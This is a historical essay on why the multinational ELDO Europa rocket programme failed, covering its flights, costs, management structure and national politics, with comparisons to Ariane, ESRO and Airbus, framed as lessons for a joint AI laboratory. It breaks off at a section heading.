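# The failure of ELDO's Europa rocket as a warning for multinational AI projects

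## What ELDO was and what happened to its Europa rocket

The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) was an intergovernmental body that six European countries and Australia founded in the early 1960s to build a satellite launcher, Europa. Britain, France and West Germany each built one stage of the rocket. Between 1964 and 1971 ELDO flew Europa, or parts of it, eleven times. None of the flights put a satellite into orbit. In 1975 ELDO became part of the new European Space Agency (ESA).

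The episode is relevant to plans for a joint AI laboratory, such as the proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics centre near Geneva. Such a laboratory would probably depend on a bargain much like ELDO's, in which several governments pay for one expensive technology and each expects part of the work in return. Historians have used ELDO's archives to document in some detail how that bargain turned out.

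### From missile to launcher

Blue Streak began around 1955 as a British ballistic missile for nuclear warheads. It burned liquid fuel and took about seven minutes to fire unless it was already ready. It was also immobile, so a Soviet strike might have destroyed it on the ground. It was also expensive. *The launch of ELDO* (Krige, 1993) reports that Britain had spent some £60 million on the missile by February 1960, and that finishing it and installing 125 of them in underground silos would have brought the total to at least £500 million. On 13 April 1960 the government told Parliament that it was cancelling Blue Streak as a weapon.

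Engineers on the Blue Streak missile project had already thought of using the missile as the first stage of a satellite launcher. An all-British launcher, with the smaller Black Knight research rocket on top, would have cost about £110 million over five years, according to estimates in *The history of ELDO. Part 1* (De Maria, 1993). Advisers in London disagreed about its merits. Solly Zuckerman, the chief scientific adviser, thought liquid-fuelled rockets were obsolete and wanted to spend the money on better satellites, launched on American rockets. In July 1960 the cabinet put off the decision, kept the Blue Streak teams at work and looked for partners to share the cost.

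France was the first to join Britain, and at a conference in Strasbourg in early 1961 the two governments proposed a five-year, £70 million programme to build a three-stage rocket that could lift a 1,000 kg satellite into low orbit. West Germany joined that June after its partners promised it the work on the third stage. Italy took the longest to agree, and Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to his Italian counterpart to urge Italy to join. The governments settled the main terms of a convention at Lancaster House in London that autumn.

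De Maria writes that the members signed the ELDO convention on 29 March 1962, while Krige and Russo (2000), in *A History of the European Space Agency*, give the date as 30 April. The convention came into force on 29 February 1964, but a temporary Preparatory Group had started coordinating the work well before then.

### Who built what, and who paid

Under the convention, each government managed its own part of the programme, usually through contracts with its own industry. ELDO's central staff in Paris, the Secretariat, coordinated this work but had little power to direct it. The cost shares that TIME magazine printed in the spring of 1966 match those in Krige and Russo, who also give the new shares that ministers agreed that July.

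| Country | Contribution | Original share of cost | Share from January 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | First stage (Blue Streak) | 38.79% | 27% |
| France | Second stage (Coralie) | 23.93% | 25% |
| West Germany | Third stage (Astris) | 22.01% | 27% |
| Italy | Test satellites | 9.78% | 12% |
| Belgium | Ground guidance station in northern Australia | 2.85% | 9%, shared with the Netherlands |
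| Netherlands | Telemetry, the radio link that carries flight data to the ground | 2.64% | 9%, shared with Belgium |
| Australia | Launch range at Woomera | In kind | In kind |

Some accounts give West Germany's original share as 18.92%. That is an earlier figure, and only 22.01% makes the column add up to 100%.

Britain's share of the cost grew during the negotiations. Based on the size of its economy, it would have paid 25%. It offered a third because about 55% of the money would be spent on Blue Streak, and therefore mostly in Britain. Six countries that had attended the early conferences then decided not to join, including Sweden, Switzerland and Spain, and Britain covered almost half of the resulting funding gap.

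### Why all the parts must work in one flight

A satellite needs a speed of roughly 28,000 km/h to stay in low orbit. A rocket can hardly reach that speed while carrying its empty tanks, so designers stack several stages, each with its own engines and fuel. Each stage drops away after it burns, leaving less weight for the next one to push. Europa stood about 33 metres tall and weighed about 105 tonnes at lift-off. Most of that weight was in the first stage, Blue Streak, which burned for some two and a half minutes. The second stage, Coralie, then fired for about a minute and a half, and the third, Astris, for five or six minutes more.

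A rocket cannot be repaired in flight. If the first two stages work perfectly but the third does not ignite, the satellite still falls back to earth. The chance of success also shrinks with each additional step that has to work. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three stages works on four flights out of five and that their failures are unrelated. The chance that all three work on the same flight is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If two stage separations and the release of the nose cone must also work, each with the same odds, the chance drops to about 26%.

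Those separations are examples of interfaces, the points where parts made by different teams must fit or work together. An interface can be mechanical, like the joint between Blue Streak and Coralie, or electrical, like the signal that starts Coralie. Later machines also have software interfaces. Systems integration is the work of making separately built parts function as one machine. It includes the authority to order changes to a part that does not fit or work with the others, even if it passes every test on its own.

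In September 1961, before ELDO existed, the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, who had helped to found CERN, warned a visiting Anglo-French delegation that splitting such a complex project between countries would make it very hard to manage. He argued that three stages and a satellite from four countries would be hard to match, and that disputes would follow if they did not fit. Amaldi was not neutral, since he also wanted to protect an Italian space programme that relied on cooperation with the United States.

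### The eleven flights

ELDO tested the rocket from the bottom stage up. Engineers first flew Blue Streak alone, then with dummy upper stages that had no working engines. They then added the working ("live") stages one at a time. The dates below are local to the launch site.

| Flight | Date | What was live | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 5 June 1964 | Blue Streak alone | Engines stopped six seconds early; classed as a success |
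| F2 | 20 October 1964 | Blue Streak alone | Success |
| F3 | 22 March 1965 | Blue Streak alone | Success |
| F4 | 24 May 1966 | Blue Streak, under dummy upper stages | Ground staff ended the flight after a little over two minutes, probably without need |
| F5 | 15 November 1966 | Blue Streak, under dummy upper stages | Success |
| F6/1 | 4 August 1967 | Blue Streak and Coralie | Coralie did not ignite |
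| F6/2 | 5 December 1967 | Blue Streak and Coralie | Coralie did not separate from Blue Streak |
| F7 | 30 November 1968 | All three stages, with a test satellite | Astris stopped five seconds after ignition |
| F8 | 3 July 1969 | All three stages, with a test satellite | Astris failed after separation |
| F9 | 12 June 1970 | All three stages, with a test satellite | The stages fired, but the nose cone stayed on and the satellite missed orbit |
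| F11 | 5 November 1971 | Europa II, with a fourth stage | Guidance failed; the rocket exploded about two and a half minutes after take-off |

Accounts give either ten or eleven Europa launches, depending on whether they count only those from Woomera. The Northern Territory Government's *1964 to 1970* lists the ten Woomera launches, while ESA (2013) counts eleven by including the last flight, from French Guiana. The flight numbers can also confuse the count, because two flights were numbered six and F10 never took place.

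Most of the disagreement over dates comes from time zones. F7 left Woomera at 23:12 Greenwich time on 29 November 1968, when it was already the morning of the 30th in Australia. Krige and Russo use the first date, and ESA's *Fifty years since first ELDO launch* (2014) uses the second. F8 has the same one-day difference. The sources vary more on F6/2, which launch lists date to 4 or 5 December and Krige and Russo date to the 6th. For F9, The National Archives' *The Blue Streak rocket* gives 12 January 1970, very likely a mistake for June.

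The early record looks good. F1 followed its planned course for more than two minutes and returned excellent data, though the fuel began to slosh as the tanks emptied and the rocket went into a corkscrew before its engines cut out. The next two flights went to plan. On F4, range staff ended the flight because faulty radar readings showed the rocket off course when it was on its planned path. ELDO may not deserve much credit for these results, because Blue Streak was a national product, built on years of military development and considerable American know-how, and would have flown much the same without any European organisation.

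Europa's trouble started when it needed a second country's hardware, the French stage Coralie, to work. After Coralie failed twice in 1967, French authorities and SEREB, a French missile company, investigated. They concluded that several key components needed replacing with types already proven in France, and that the electrical and electronic systems needed major improvement. The French delegate told the ELDO Council that Coralie needed "surgery not medicine". A full redesign would have delayed the first flight of the German stage by at least a year, so the Council instead flew a slightly modified Coralie, which worked on flight F7.

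All four flights of the complete rocket failed. On F7, Astris separated and lit but then lost thrust, apparently because of a large helium leak combined with strong vibration. The test satellite still separated, and ground stations tracked it for about 15 minutes as it fell. General Robert Aubinière, the president of the ELDO Council, told ministers that the flight had removed all doubt about the organisation's technical ability, a claim Krige and Russo attribute to his anger. Astris failed again on F8. F9 came closest to succeeding, as all three stages worked but the nose cone did not separate.

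For its last flight, ELDO moved to Kourou in French Guiana and used Europa II, a version with an additional small stage for higher orbits. The rocket exploded before it could use that stage. The investigating committee found fault with the way the parts were joined rather than with the parts themselves, according to Inventing Europe's *Europe goes up with a bang*, an online history of European technology.

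The six consecutive failures had at least four different immediate causes, so fixing one design flaw would not have prevented them all. The failures alone do not show that international cooperation was at fault. New rockets of the period often failed, and ELDO flew the complete Europa only four times, so its engineers had few chances to find a fault, correct it and try again.

### Rising costs and slipping dates

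The 1961 figure of £70 million equalled $196 million. ELDO counted in "monetary units" worth a dollar each, so its later figures can be compared directly. By the time the Council first met in May 1964, spending had reached $151.7 million, and no upper stage had flown. The Secretariat then proposed $329 million for the same programme, or about $400 million with a reserve for unforeseen costs. The Council settled on $335 million in December 1965, but TIME printed the $400 million figure as the current estimate in 1966.

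Up to this point the goal was still Europa I, the three-stage rocket of 1961, but its estimated cost had risen by 71% without the reserve and about doubled with it. Its expected performance had fallen because the upper stages had turned out heavier and weaker than planned.

The next cost increase came partly from a decision to build more. Communications satellites had become the main commercial use of space, and the best place for them was geostationary orbit, nearly 36,000 km up, where a satellite stays above one spot on the earth. Europa I could not reach that orbit, so in July 1966 ministers approved a new guidance system, the equatorial launch base and Europa II, which was to place 150 kg there. They capped the cost of the whole programme at $626 million, more than three times the first estimate, though it would be unfair to call all of the difference an overrun.

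In May 1968 a working group under L. Williams, a British official, reported that the programme would exceed its ceiling and cost between $710 million and $770 million. Ministers had set aside a reserve of $107 million in 1966, but only $22 million remained after 18 months. Britain refused to pay towards anything above the ceiling, so ELDO dropped flights and part of the satellite work to stay within it. By 1971 Europa had yet to reach orbit, and spending on it had passed £250 million. That was about $600 million at the exchange rate of the day, roughly three times the 1961 estimate in dollars.

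The schedule slipped about as badly. De Maria describes a 1961 plan in which Blue Streak would fly alone in 1962 and 1963, flights with dummy upper stages would follow by the end of 1964, and the complete rocket would fly three times in 1965. In April 1962 the Preparatory Group drew up what it considered a more realistic schedule, with everything finished by December 1966. The complete rocket first flew almost two years after that date.

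### The end of Europa and the start of ESA

After the explosion at Kourou, ELDO postponed the next launch while it reviewed the project. The rocket for that flight, F12, had already arrived in French Guiana. By then Britain had stopped paying for new launcher work, although it still supplied Blue Streak, and France and West Germany were paying most of the cost of Europa II. On 27 April 1973 the remaining members abandoned Europa.

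They still wanted a European launcher. Later that year, ministers agreed on a new rocket and the basis for a single space agency, in a bargain that ESA's *A history of the European Space Agency* calls the Second Package Deal. Delegates named the rocket Ariane that September. ELDO's sister organisation for space science, the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), had meanwhile put several satellites into orbit on American launchers, so the new agency had more than ELDO's record to build on. A conference in Brussels approved the ESA convention on 15 April 1975, and ESA took over the work of ELDO and ESRO.

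Responsibility for Ariane was divided differently than it had been for Europa. Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979, and ESA's *A-Z of European Space* records the launch as a success.

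## The case that divided work and a weak centre caused the failure

Krige and Russo (1994) point out in *Reflections on Europe in Space* that most explanations of Europa's failure stress how ELDO divided and managed the work. On this view, nobody ran the project as a whole, because each government supervised its own firms and the Secretariat could only coordinate them. ELDO also had no prime contractor, a single firm or agency that is responsible for the whole product and directs the other suppliers. So when two parts did not work together, it was nobody's job to notice or fix the problem.

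### The Secretariat's powers

Under the ELDO convention, any government could place the contracts for its own share of the work, using its own procedures and at ELDO's expense. The Secretariat could place contracts too, but only with the consent of the government on whose territory the firm would do the work.

*The history of ELDO* (De Maria, 1993) traces this rule to work that began before the convention took effect. British and French firms were already working on the first two stages under government contracts, and their governments had to keep that work going until then. Letting the two governments carry on was simplest, and the convention gave the other members the same right.

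Britain and France knew how to supervise rocket contracts, but the other members had little such experience. De Maria reports that these members passed their contractors' requirements on to ELDO's central staff without checking them. The central staff could not easily check them either. At the end of 1962 the Preparatory Group had only 53 people, all on loan from governments, and it could decide nothing unless every member agreed. Members did not approve its first technical budget until October of that year.

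Hermann Bondi, who ran ESRO from 1967 to 1971, later wrote of ELDO's structure that "of course it could not work". Bondi had hindsight, but others saw the problem early. In May 1964, a month before the first flight, the British chairman of the Preparatory Group, D.W.G.L. de Havilland, told the ELDO Council that the division of work and the Secretariat's lack of real powers were making a difficult task harder.

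ESRO is a useful comparison because it started at about the same time with many of the same members. Under its convention, ESRO could sign its own contracts, and its staff could not take instructions from governments. The comparison is limited, though, because ESRO flew its satellites on American launchers and never had to build a rocket.

The division of work also made Europa's design hard to change. In early 1965 a working group under W.H. Stephens, ELDO's technical director, looked for cheaper ways to reach a more powerful launcher. Every member except the French favoured dropping Coralie and building a two-stage rocket. They estimated this would save about $50 million and give Europe a launcher slightly better than the successful American Thor-Delta. But it would have left French firms without work for a time, and the French members refused. The governments kept Coralie, which failed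 on both of its flights in 1967. The working group had not predicted those failures, but the dispute over its proposal shows how an engineering choice could become an argument about which country would lose its part of the rocket.

### Attempts to strengthen the centre

In July 1966, after costs had risen sharply, ministers agreed to give the Secretariat more control. Hansard (1966), the record of debates in the British Parliament, lists the changes. The Secretariat would place contracts directly, using tenders and fixed prices where possible. ELDO would also set up separate management directorates for its projects, appoint inspectors and review the projects every year. By December it had appointed directors for Europa I and Europa II and was forming an international group to oversee the industrial work on Europa II.

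At the same meeting, however, ministers made these new powers harder to use. They agreed that each country should receive industrial work worth at least 80% of its contribution. This was a version of geographic return, the rule that a country's firms receive contracts roughly in proportion to what its government pays. Frederick Mulley, the British minister of aviation, told Parliament that the real aim was to spend each country's whole contribution in that country as far as possible, apart from administrative costs. Italy agreed to pay a larger share of the cost only if it got the main responsibility for one of the new motors on Europa II. Under these terms, the Secretariat would have struggled to move work from a weak contractor to a better one abroad.

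The question of who was in charge came up again in October 1968, when Italy proposed that each country pay for overspending that arose on its territory for technical reasons. This would have given governments a reason to keep their contractors' costs down. The Secretariat and the Council objected that the proposal went against the 1966 decision, under which the Secretariat was supposed to deal with the firms.

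### Where the faults lay

The table sorts Europa's six consecutive failures by whether the fault lay inside one country's stage or at an interface. Only interface faults directly support the argument about divided work, because a fault inside one country's stage could just as well have happened in a national project.

| Flight | What went wrong | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| F6/1 (1967) | Coralie did not ignite | French stage |
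| F6/2 (1967) | Coralie did not separate from Blue Streak | French stage |
| F7 (1968) | Astris lost thrust, apparently from a helium leak and vibration | German stage |
| F8 (1969) | Astris had an electrical fault | German stage |
| F9 (1970) | A plug came loose, the nose cone stayed on and Astris lost thrust | Possibly an interface, and also the German stage |
| F11 (1971) | The guidance computer stopped | Probably an interface, though the computer was also poor |

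Four of the six failures therefore began inside a single country's stage. Krige and Russo attribute both 1967 failures to malfunctions in Coralie, even though F6/2 happened at the joint between the British and French stages. The British minister of technology, Tony Benn, also spoke of "two failures of the French second stage" in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1968).

F9 is harder to classify. The plug came loose while Blue Streak was still firing, and the nose cone later failed to come off. If the plug carried the signal that released the nose cone, this was an interface failure. But a faulty valve in Astris also let helium escape, which gradually reduced the stage's thrust. The rocket was about 10% short of the speed it needed and fell into the Caribbean.

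A stronger centre might still have prevented some of the faults inside the stages, for example by inspecting the hardware and rejecting poor work. The Coralie failures are not good evidence for this, because in that case the national team was more cautious than the centre. The French wanted a redesign, but ELDO's technical committee and Secretariat preferred a quick fix.

### The 1971 explosion and the review

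The last flight provides the best evidence for the argument. Europa II flew normally for 130 seconds. Then the guidance computer failed and other things went wrong at the same time. The rocket began to tilt to one side and broke up 20 seconds later. The ELDO Council set up a commission to examine the management of the project as well as the technical cause. General Robert Aubinière, then head of the French space agency, CNES, and soon to be ELDO's Secretary General, led the commission and reported in the spring of 1972.

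The commission found serious faults in the wiring of Astris. One German firm, MBB, had made the electrical system in the upper section of the stage, and another, ERNO, the one in the lower section. The wiring between the two systems broke basic rules of electrical design, such as keeping power cables away from wires that carry weak signals to prevent interference. Nobody took responsibility for this wiring, not even ASAT, the consortium in charge of the stage. The commission thought simple faults of this kind had probably stopped the computer.

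A similar problem arose with the guidance and control units that the British firm Marconi supplied and a German team installed in Astris. According to Inventing Europe, Marconi provided no further information about the units, and the German team did not know how they worked and took no responsibility for them. The work remained divided even at the launch site. In *Reflections on Europe in Space*, Krige and Russo repeat one eyewitness account that each stage arrived in French Guiana with its own national team of engineers, who had written their own computer programs to monitor it.

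However, the computer was also partly at fault. It was a prototype from the development of the Jaguar fighter aircraft. The Jaguar's makers had since replaced the computer, and no other project was using it operationally. The commission considered it defective because of poor manufacturing and inspection standards. Inventing Europe therefore goes too far in writing that the problem was not with the individual parts.

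The faulty wiring ran between two German firms. Even within one country, an interface can be left with nobody responsible for it, so the wiring is stronger evidence of weak management than of problems with international cooperation. The Marconi units are better evidence that national borders made things worse, because their supplier and installer worked in different countries.

The commission blamed much of this on the Secretariat's limited technical authority, which meant that the 1966 reforms had largely failed. By then ELDO was placing its own contracts, but most had serious gaps, such as incomplete specifications. Its technical staff were too far from the design work, and the firms treated them as bureaucrats. The Secretariat was partly at fault too, because it had no adequate chain of command and had not made clear who was responsible for what. ELDO evidently needed engineers who knew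 the hardware and had the standing to overrule a contractor, as well as the legal right to sign contracts.

Aubinière had an interest in these conclusions, since he was about to lead the organisation that his commission wanted to strengthen. But the findings about the wiring were specific enough for other engineers to check. The commission judged the rocket unfit to fly as it stood. It thought ELDO could launch again in the summer of 1973, with a normal chance of success, if governments provided another 21 to 27 million monetary units and turned the Secretariat into a central technical authority that could impose its decisions on contractors. The governments abandoned Europa instead, so nobody found out whether this plan would have worked.

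### Ariane as a comparison

Ariane is the closest thing to a test of Aubinière's remedy. CNES set out the original design, for a French national launcher, in September 1972. That December the French minister responsible, Jean Charbonnel, offered it to the rest of Europe on conditions very different from ELDO's. CNES would manage the project. The prime contractor would be a French firm or a French-led consortium, and it would choose its foreign partners with cost, schedule and quality in mind. In return, France would pay most of the bill and bear the development risks, including most of any overrun.

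On 1 August 1973, after negotiating all night, ministers agreed that France would pay 62.5% of the cost of the Ariane launcher. West Germany had offered about 18.5%, and Belgium agreed to pay 5%. CNES managed Ariane on behalf of ESA and had authority over the whole rocket. Britain had no such authority over Europa, even though its 39% was the largest share when ELDO began.

The results were far better than Europa's. The original version, Ariane 1, succeeded on nine of its eleven flights, including the first.

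ESA kept geographic return, but this did not have to cause the same trouble for Ariane, because the rule can work in different ways. ELDO's founders gave each country a part of the rocket before anyone had designed the whole. ESRO asked groups of firms from several countries to compete for a contract. If two bids were roughly equal, it chose the one that would do more to even out the distribution of work. This let ESRO share out the work while still comparing bids for the whole job.

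Ariane's partners also did some political bargaining over parts. Britain agreed to contribute £4 million in return for British firms supplying the inertial guidance system, which tracks a rocket's movement with on-board instruments. The same kind of equipment had failed on the last Europa. A project can apparently survive this sort of division of work if one body has authority over the design and can make the suppliers' parts work together.

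Geographic return caused problems even in ESRO. In the mid-1960s France's share of the technically interesting contracts was about twice its share of the budget, while Spain and Denmark got less than half of what a split proportional to contributions would have given them. Spain threatened to leave in 1968 and Denmark in 1970, and Denmark withdrew at the end of 1971. Such disputes continue under a strong centre, though it can keep them from affecting the engineering.

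Ariane had better management than Europa, but much of its technology was also simpler or more familiar. CNES took the first stage from a design for Europa III, the rocket ELDO had planned next, and based the second stage on the first, using the same materials and type of engine. The third stage was more ambitious because it burned liquid hydrogen, but development of its engine was already well advanced. CNES put Ariane's cost at about 1,900 million francs, including a reserve, compared with about 3,100 million for Europa III.

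France had also learned from ELDO. Krige and Russo write in *Reflections on Europe in Space* that the French had seen how not to manage a large project, and that CNES had built up its own expertise by working on Europa. Some of Ariane's success may therefore have resulted from ELDO's failures. The two rockets differed in so many ways that it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from putting one agency in charge.

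France also had an unusually strong claim to run the Ariane programme, because it was paying almost two-thirds of the cost and could have built the launcher as a national project. Ariane's success therefore does not show that governments paying roughly equal shares would give a common organisation the same authority.

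## The case that governments' conflicting aims caused the failure

ELDO's founders chose not to give the Secretariat real authority over the rocket. The rival explanation of Europa's failure treats the Secretariat's weakness as a symptom of the governments' conflicting aims. On this view, governments joined ELDO for different reasons, kept control of their own stages to protect their interests, and lost patience when the rocket stopped serving those interests.

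Krige and Russo defend a version of this explanation in *Reflections on Europe in Space*. They stress that the members had uneven experience with rockets and that launchers were close to being weapons. Sebesta explains in *Choosing its own way* that a satellite launcher can carry a nuclear warhead after some changes, mostly to its guidance and re-entry vehicle. Governments managed their own contracts, so they could decide how much to tell their partners. Neutral Sweden and Switzerland joined ESRO but stayed out of ELDO because of this military connection.

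### What each government wanted

Britain wanted to salvage its investment in Blue Streak. Krige reports that it spent £350,000 a month keeping the Blue Streak teams and facilities on hold while ministers looked for partners, which made cancellation more embarrassing the longer they looked. Macmillan also hoped to take Britain into the European Economic Community (EEC) and thought a joint rocket would help prove that Britain was a reliable partner. But the French president, Charles de Gaulle, vetoed British membership in January 1963, so Britain lost its main political reason for the project more than a year before the ELDO convention came into force.

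France wanted know-how for its nuclear missiles. In December 1960 French officials asked for British information on inertial guidance and on nose cones that could survive re-entry. They did so partly for budgetary reasons. French scientists refused to let the rocket use up their research money, so the armed forces would have to fund it, and their minister needed something of military value to show parliament. The French dropped the condition just before the Strasbourg conference, around the time that de Gaulle and Macmillan discussed the rocket in person. Krige nevertheless thinks de Gaulle's main motive was access to British technology and, through it, American technology.

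The West German cabinet was divided. The defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, preferred to build an American rocket under licence, and in March 1961 the government suggested that the whole consortium consider doing so. The transport minister listened to the engineer Eugen Sänger, who expected reusable spacecraft to replace rockets like Blue Streak. The cabinet agreed to join only after a group of experts, some of them from industry, unanimously recommended it. For German engineers, a European project was an acceptable way back into rocketry after the V-2, the missile that Nazi Germany had fired at Britain and Belgium.

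In Italy, Amaldi objected that the project offered Italian industry nothing of interest and that the rocket would be obsolete by the time it was ready. Italian engineers became more favourable once they saw that building the test satellite would fit their national programme. The other governments also set aside £2 million for a study of more advanced launchers, preferably with an Italian in charge.

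These differences alone did not cause ELDO's failure. Partners in a joint project often want different things from it, and a rocket that worked on time and within budget would have satisfied most of these governments. The differences became serious when costs rose and ministers had to decide what Europa was for. According to Krige and Russo, ELDO's founders had no specific use or users in mind. The nearest thing to a customer was ESRO's planned large astronomical satellite, which had determined how much Europa should lift, but ESRO later abandoned it.

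### The funding crises and Britain's withdrawal

In January 1965 France proposed to stop work on Europa's upper stages, cancel the flights after F4 and move straight to a more powerful launcher that burned liquid hydrogen. The other members calculated that this would save at most $130 million and leave engineers in several countries with little to do for three to five years. Their own plan, to drop Coralie, was no more acceptable to France. ELDO carried on with the original rocket because its members could not agree on a cheaper one.

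Britain objected next. In February 1966 it told its partners it doubted that ELDO would produce anything worthwhile. At a ministerial meeting in April, Mulley pointed out that Britain had spent almost £100 million on the project, including the relevant work on Blue Streak before ELDO. This was about twice as much as all its partners combined. He expected Europa to be obsolete and more expensive than American rockets. One of these, the Titan IIIC, would be available in 1967, two years before Europa's last planned test.

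The other ministers shared his concern about costs but thought he was applying the wrong test. In 1965 the American satellite Early Bird had begun carrying telephone calls across the Atlantic, with 240 channels compared with 317 on all the existing Atlantic cables. The German minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, argued that relying on foreign launchers would give the supplier a monopoly. Pierre Harmel of Belgium asked how Europeans could expect the Americans to treat them as partners if they had never achieved anything significant on their own. Italy's minister added that cancelling Europa would probably cost as much as finishing it. Britain stayed in, and in July its partners agreed to cut its share of the cost.

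The compromise lasted less than two years. In April 1968 the British government announced that it would accept no new financial commitments to ELDO, because it saw no economically worthwhile use for the launcher. It would supply any Blue Streaks needed after flight F12 only on commercial terms. France replied that it would continue only if every member took part, and it wanted a long-term British commitment. An austerity plan then saved $45 million, but most of the cuts fell on Italy and Belgium, which both demanded compensation. That autumn a committee of officials suggested making the launcher programme optional, so that Britain could stay in the European space effort without paying for a rocket.

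Britain had decided to stop funding future work on Europa before the complete rocket had flown. The timing is good evidence that the failed flights were not the main reason for its withdrawal, but much weaker evidence that the withdrawal caused the failures. Britain was the least committed of the large members, yet its stage, Blue Streak, caused none of the six consecutive failures. Coralie and Astris, which caused most of them, came from the two governments that most wanted a launcher, so the engineers' experience seems to have mattered more than their governments' commitment.

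Political disputes could still have done damage indirectly, by leaving less money for tests and repairs. But the faulty wiring in Astris was a basic engineering mistake, and agreement between ministers on the rocket's purpose would not have corrected it.

### The pull of American launchers

Governments did not have to agree, because they had other ways to reach space. They accepted that national programmes would come second to CERN in particle physics, but European collaboration in space was, as Krige and Russo put it, "an option, not a 'necessity'". The larger countries had national programmes, and from 1959 the United States offered to launch European scientific experiments.

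In 1969 the Americans also invited Europe to help build the vehicles that would follow the Apollo moon programme, including the space shuttle. Europe's share would have been up to 10% of the cost, or about $1 billion over ten years. That was roughly what a new European launcher would cost, and governments doubted they could afford both.

The American offers also came with conditions. The United States dominated Intelsat, the international organisation for satellite communications, and did not want to help create a competitor. A 1971 American letter, reprinted in *The Development of International Space Cooperation*, acknowledged that European space ministers were most concerned about the availability of launchers.

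Their main test case was Symphonie, a pair of French and German communications satellites. In 1968 NASA said it would launch them for a fee if both sides agreed the project was experimental. The project's managers took this to mean that NASA would refuse to launch a working commercial system, and they planned to use Europa II instead. When ELDO abandoned Europa in 1973, they had to go back to NASA, which launched the satellites in 1974 and 1975. According to Badenoch's *The unfinished Symphonie*, the contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses. The 1974 agreement did leave some room for an operational service, but only if France and West Germany followed Intelsat's decisions.

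Cheap American launches for science therefore supported Britain's argument that Europe did not need its own rocket, while American restrictions on commercial satellites supported France's argument that it did. Neither policy can explain why Europa's stages failed in flight, but together they help explain why the governments gave up Europa but still wanted a European launcher.

The United States also contributed more directly to ELDO's end. ELDO was to handle Europe's work on a "space tug", a vehicle for moving satellites between orbits, until the United States decided not to build it with Europe. Krige and Russo count this among the reasons for ELDO's dissolution, along with France's decision to lead Ariane and British pressure for a single space agency. They therefore warn against attributing ELDO's end only to its failed launches.

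### How much the failures prove

Europa failed on all four attempts to reach orbit. How surprising this is depends on how often a new rocket of the period should have been expected to work. If such a rocket had a 30% chance of success on each flight, and the flights were independent, the probability of four straight failures would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so Europa's record would be ordinary bad luck. With a 66% chance of success, the probability would be 0.34⁴, or about 1%, and the four failures would be strong evidence that something was wrong.

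Rockets built by single countries show which assumption is more realistic. The table counts only attempts to put a satellite into orbit.

| Rocket | Country | Attempts | Reached orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard (1957–59) | United States | 11 | 3 |
| Diamant A (1965–67) | France | 4 | 4 |
| Lambda 4S (1966–70) | Japan | 5 | 1 |
| Black Arrow (1970–71) | Britain | 2 | 1 |
| Europa (1968–71) | ELDO members | 4 | 0 |

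International cooperation can't explain the repeated failures of two national rockets, Japan's Lambda 4S and the American Vanguard. Lambda 4S, the closest match to Europa's record, failed four times between September 1966 and September 1969 before putting the satellite Ohsumi into orbit on 11 February 1970. On the fourth flight, leftover thrust drove the spent third stage into the fourth after they had separated, so a national team could also have problems between stages. Vanguard failed twice before its first success in March 1958, then failed four more times in a row.

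Together the four national rockets reached orbit on 9 of 22 attempts, or 41%. At that rate, four straight failures would happen about 12% of the time. The true rate for new rockets may well have been lower, since the sample leaves out programmes that never reached orbit. Europa's flight record alone is therefore weak evidence against either its organisation or its politics.

The success of France's Diamant rocket counts against the view that Europa's failures were bad luck. Diamant, with SEREB as prime contractor, reached orbit on its first attempt in November 1965, almost two years before the first failure of Coralie, Europa's French second stage. The comparison is inexact because Diamant was much smaller than Europa and followed a series of French test rockets, but it does show that French engineers could make a three-stage rocket work when one firm was in charge.

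A fifth Europa would probably have failed without repairs, since Aubinière's commission had judged the rocket unfit to fly as it stood. If success rates of 30% and 66% are assumed to be equally likely at the start, four failures raise the probability of the lower rate to about 95%. The next flight would then have only about a 32% chance of success. Engineers can improve those odds by finding and fixing faults, as the Japanese team did. Europa needed that work before a fifth attempt, but its governments were unwilling to pay for both.

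Japan could also make a fifth attempt much more easily. Lambda 4S weighed about nine tonnes, compared with Europa's 105, and its builders did not need six other governments to agree to another flight.

### ESRO and Airbus

ESRO got its satellites built despite its members' conflicting aims, which suggests that such conflicts alone are not enough to ruin a joint project. All six of ELDO's European members also belonged to ESRO, and they quarrelled there too. Britain insisted on strict limits to ESRO's budget. In 1968 Italy refused to pay for two satellites in which its industry had little part, setting a precedent for optional programmes.

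ESRO did not have to build a rocket, and scientists were waiting to use its satellites. Governments also had less reason to guard those satellites than missile technology. ESRO's success shows that governments with different aims could cooperate, but not that they would have given ELDO the same freedom.

Airbus came closer to ELDO's way of dividing the work. British engineers designed the wings of its first airliner, German firms built much of the fuselage, and French firms built the cockpit section and assembled the aircraft. The British government withdrew in 1969, a year after it refused to fund Europa any further, but the British manufacturer Hawker Siddeley stayed and kept making the wings. The airliner first flew in 1972, and a Belfer Center report on European space companies now cites Airbus as a precedent for catching up with American competitors.

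Airbus had advantages that ELDO lacked. Its partners set up a central company to coordinate the work and sell the aircraft, and the airlines that bought them had good reason to complain about a bad product. Engineers could also inspect an airliner after a test flight and fly it again, whereas each Europa launch used up a rocket. Even so, Airbus is a strong counterexample to the idea that a project must fail if its work is divided by country or a major government withdraws.

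Nouveau (2026), in *Airbus of… Lessons for European Industrial Collaboration*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, compares Airbus with other European projects. These include the computer consortium Unidata, the cloud and data project Gaia-X and the satellite navigation system Galileo. She identifies four factors that strongly influence whether such projects succeed:

- how attractive the partners' alternatives are, since cooperation is harder to sustain when governments or firms have good options elsewhere;
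- whether the partners bring different skills or compete for the same technologies, contracts and customers;
- how far governments can shape demand, for example by buying the product themselves;
- whether the partners believe that they are getting a fair return on what they put in.

The factors fit ELDO's history fairly well, though CERRE's summary of the paper does not list ELDO among its cases. American launchers were an attractive alternative, especially for Britain. The partners' stages were meant to complement one another, yet members could seriously propose a rocket without the French stage. Italy and Belgium felt cheated when the 1968 cuts fell on their work.

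The governments' biggest missed opportunity may have been to create demand, because they were the main buyers of satellites and launches. In 1967 a committee under the French engineer Jean-Pierre Causse recommended ordering a first batch of five launchers, to be built at two a year. Krige and Russo also describe a 1968 report in which the Belgian minister Théo Lefèvre complained that European governments paid for research without creating a market for the results. A firm order would have given ELDO a customer and a reason to keep flying, though it would not have made the rocket reliable.

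### Where the two explanations disagree

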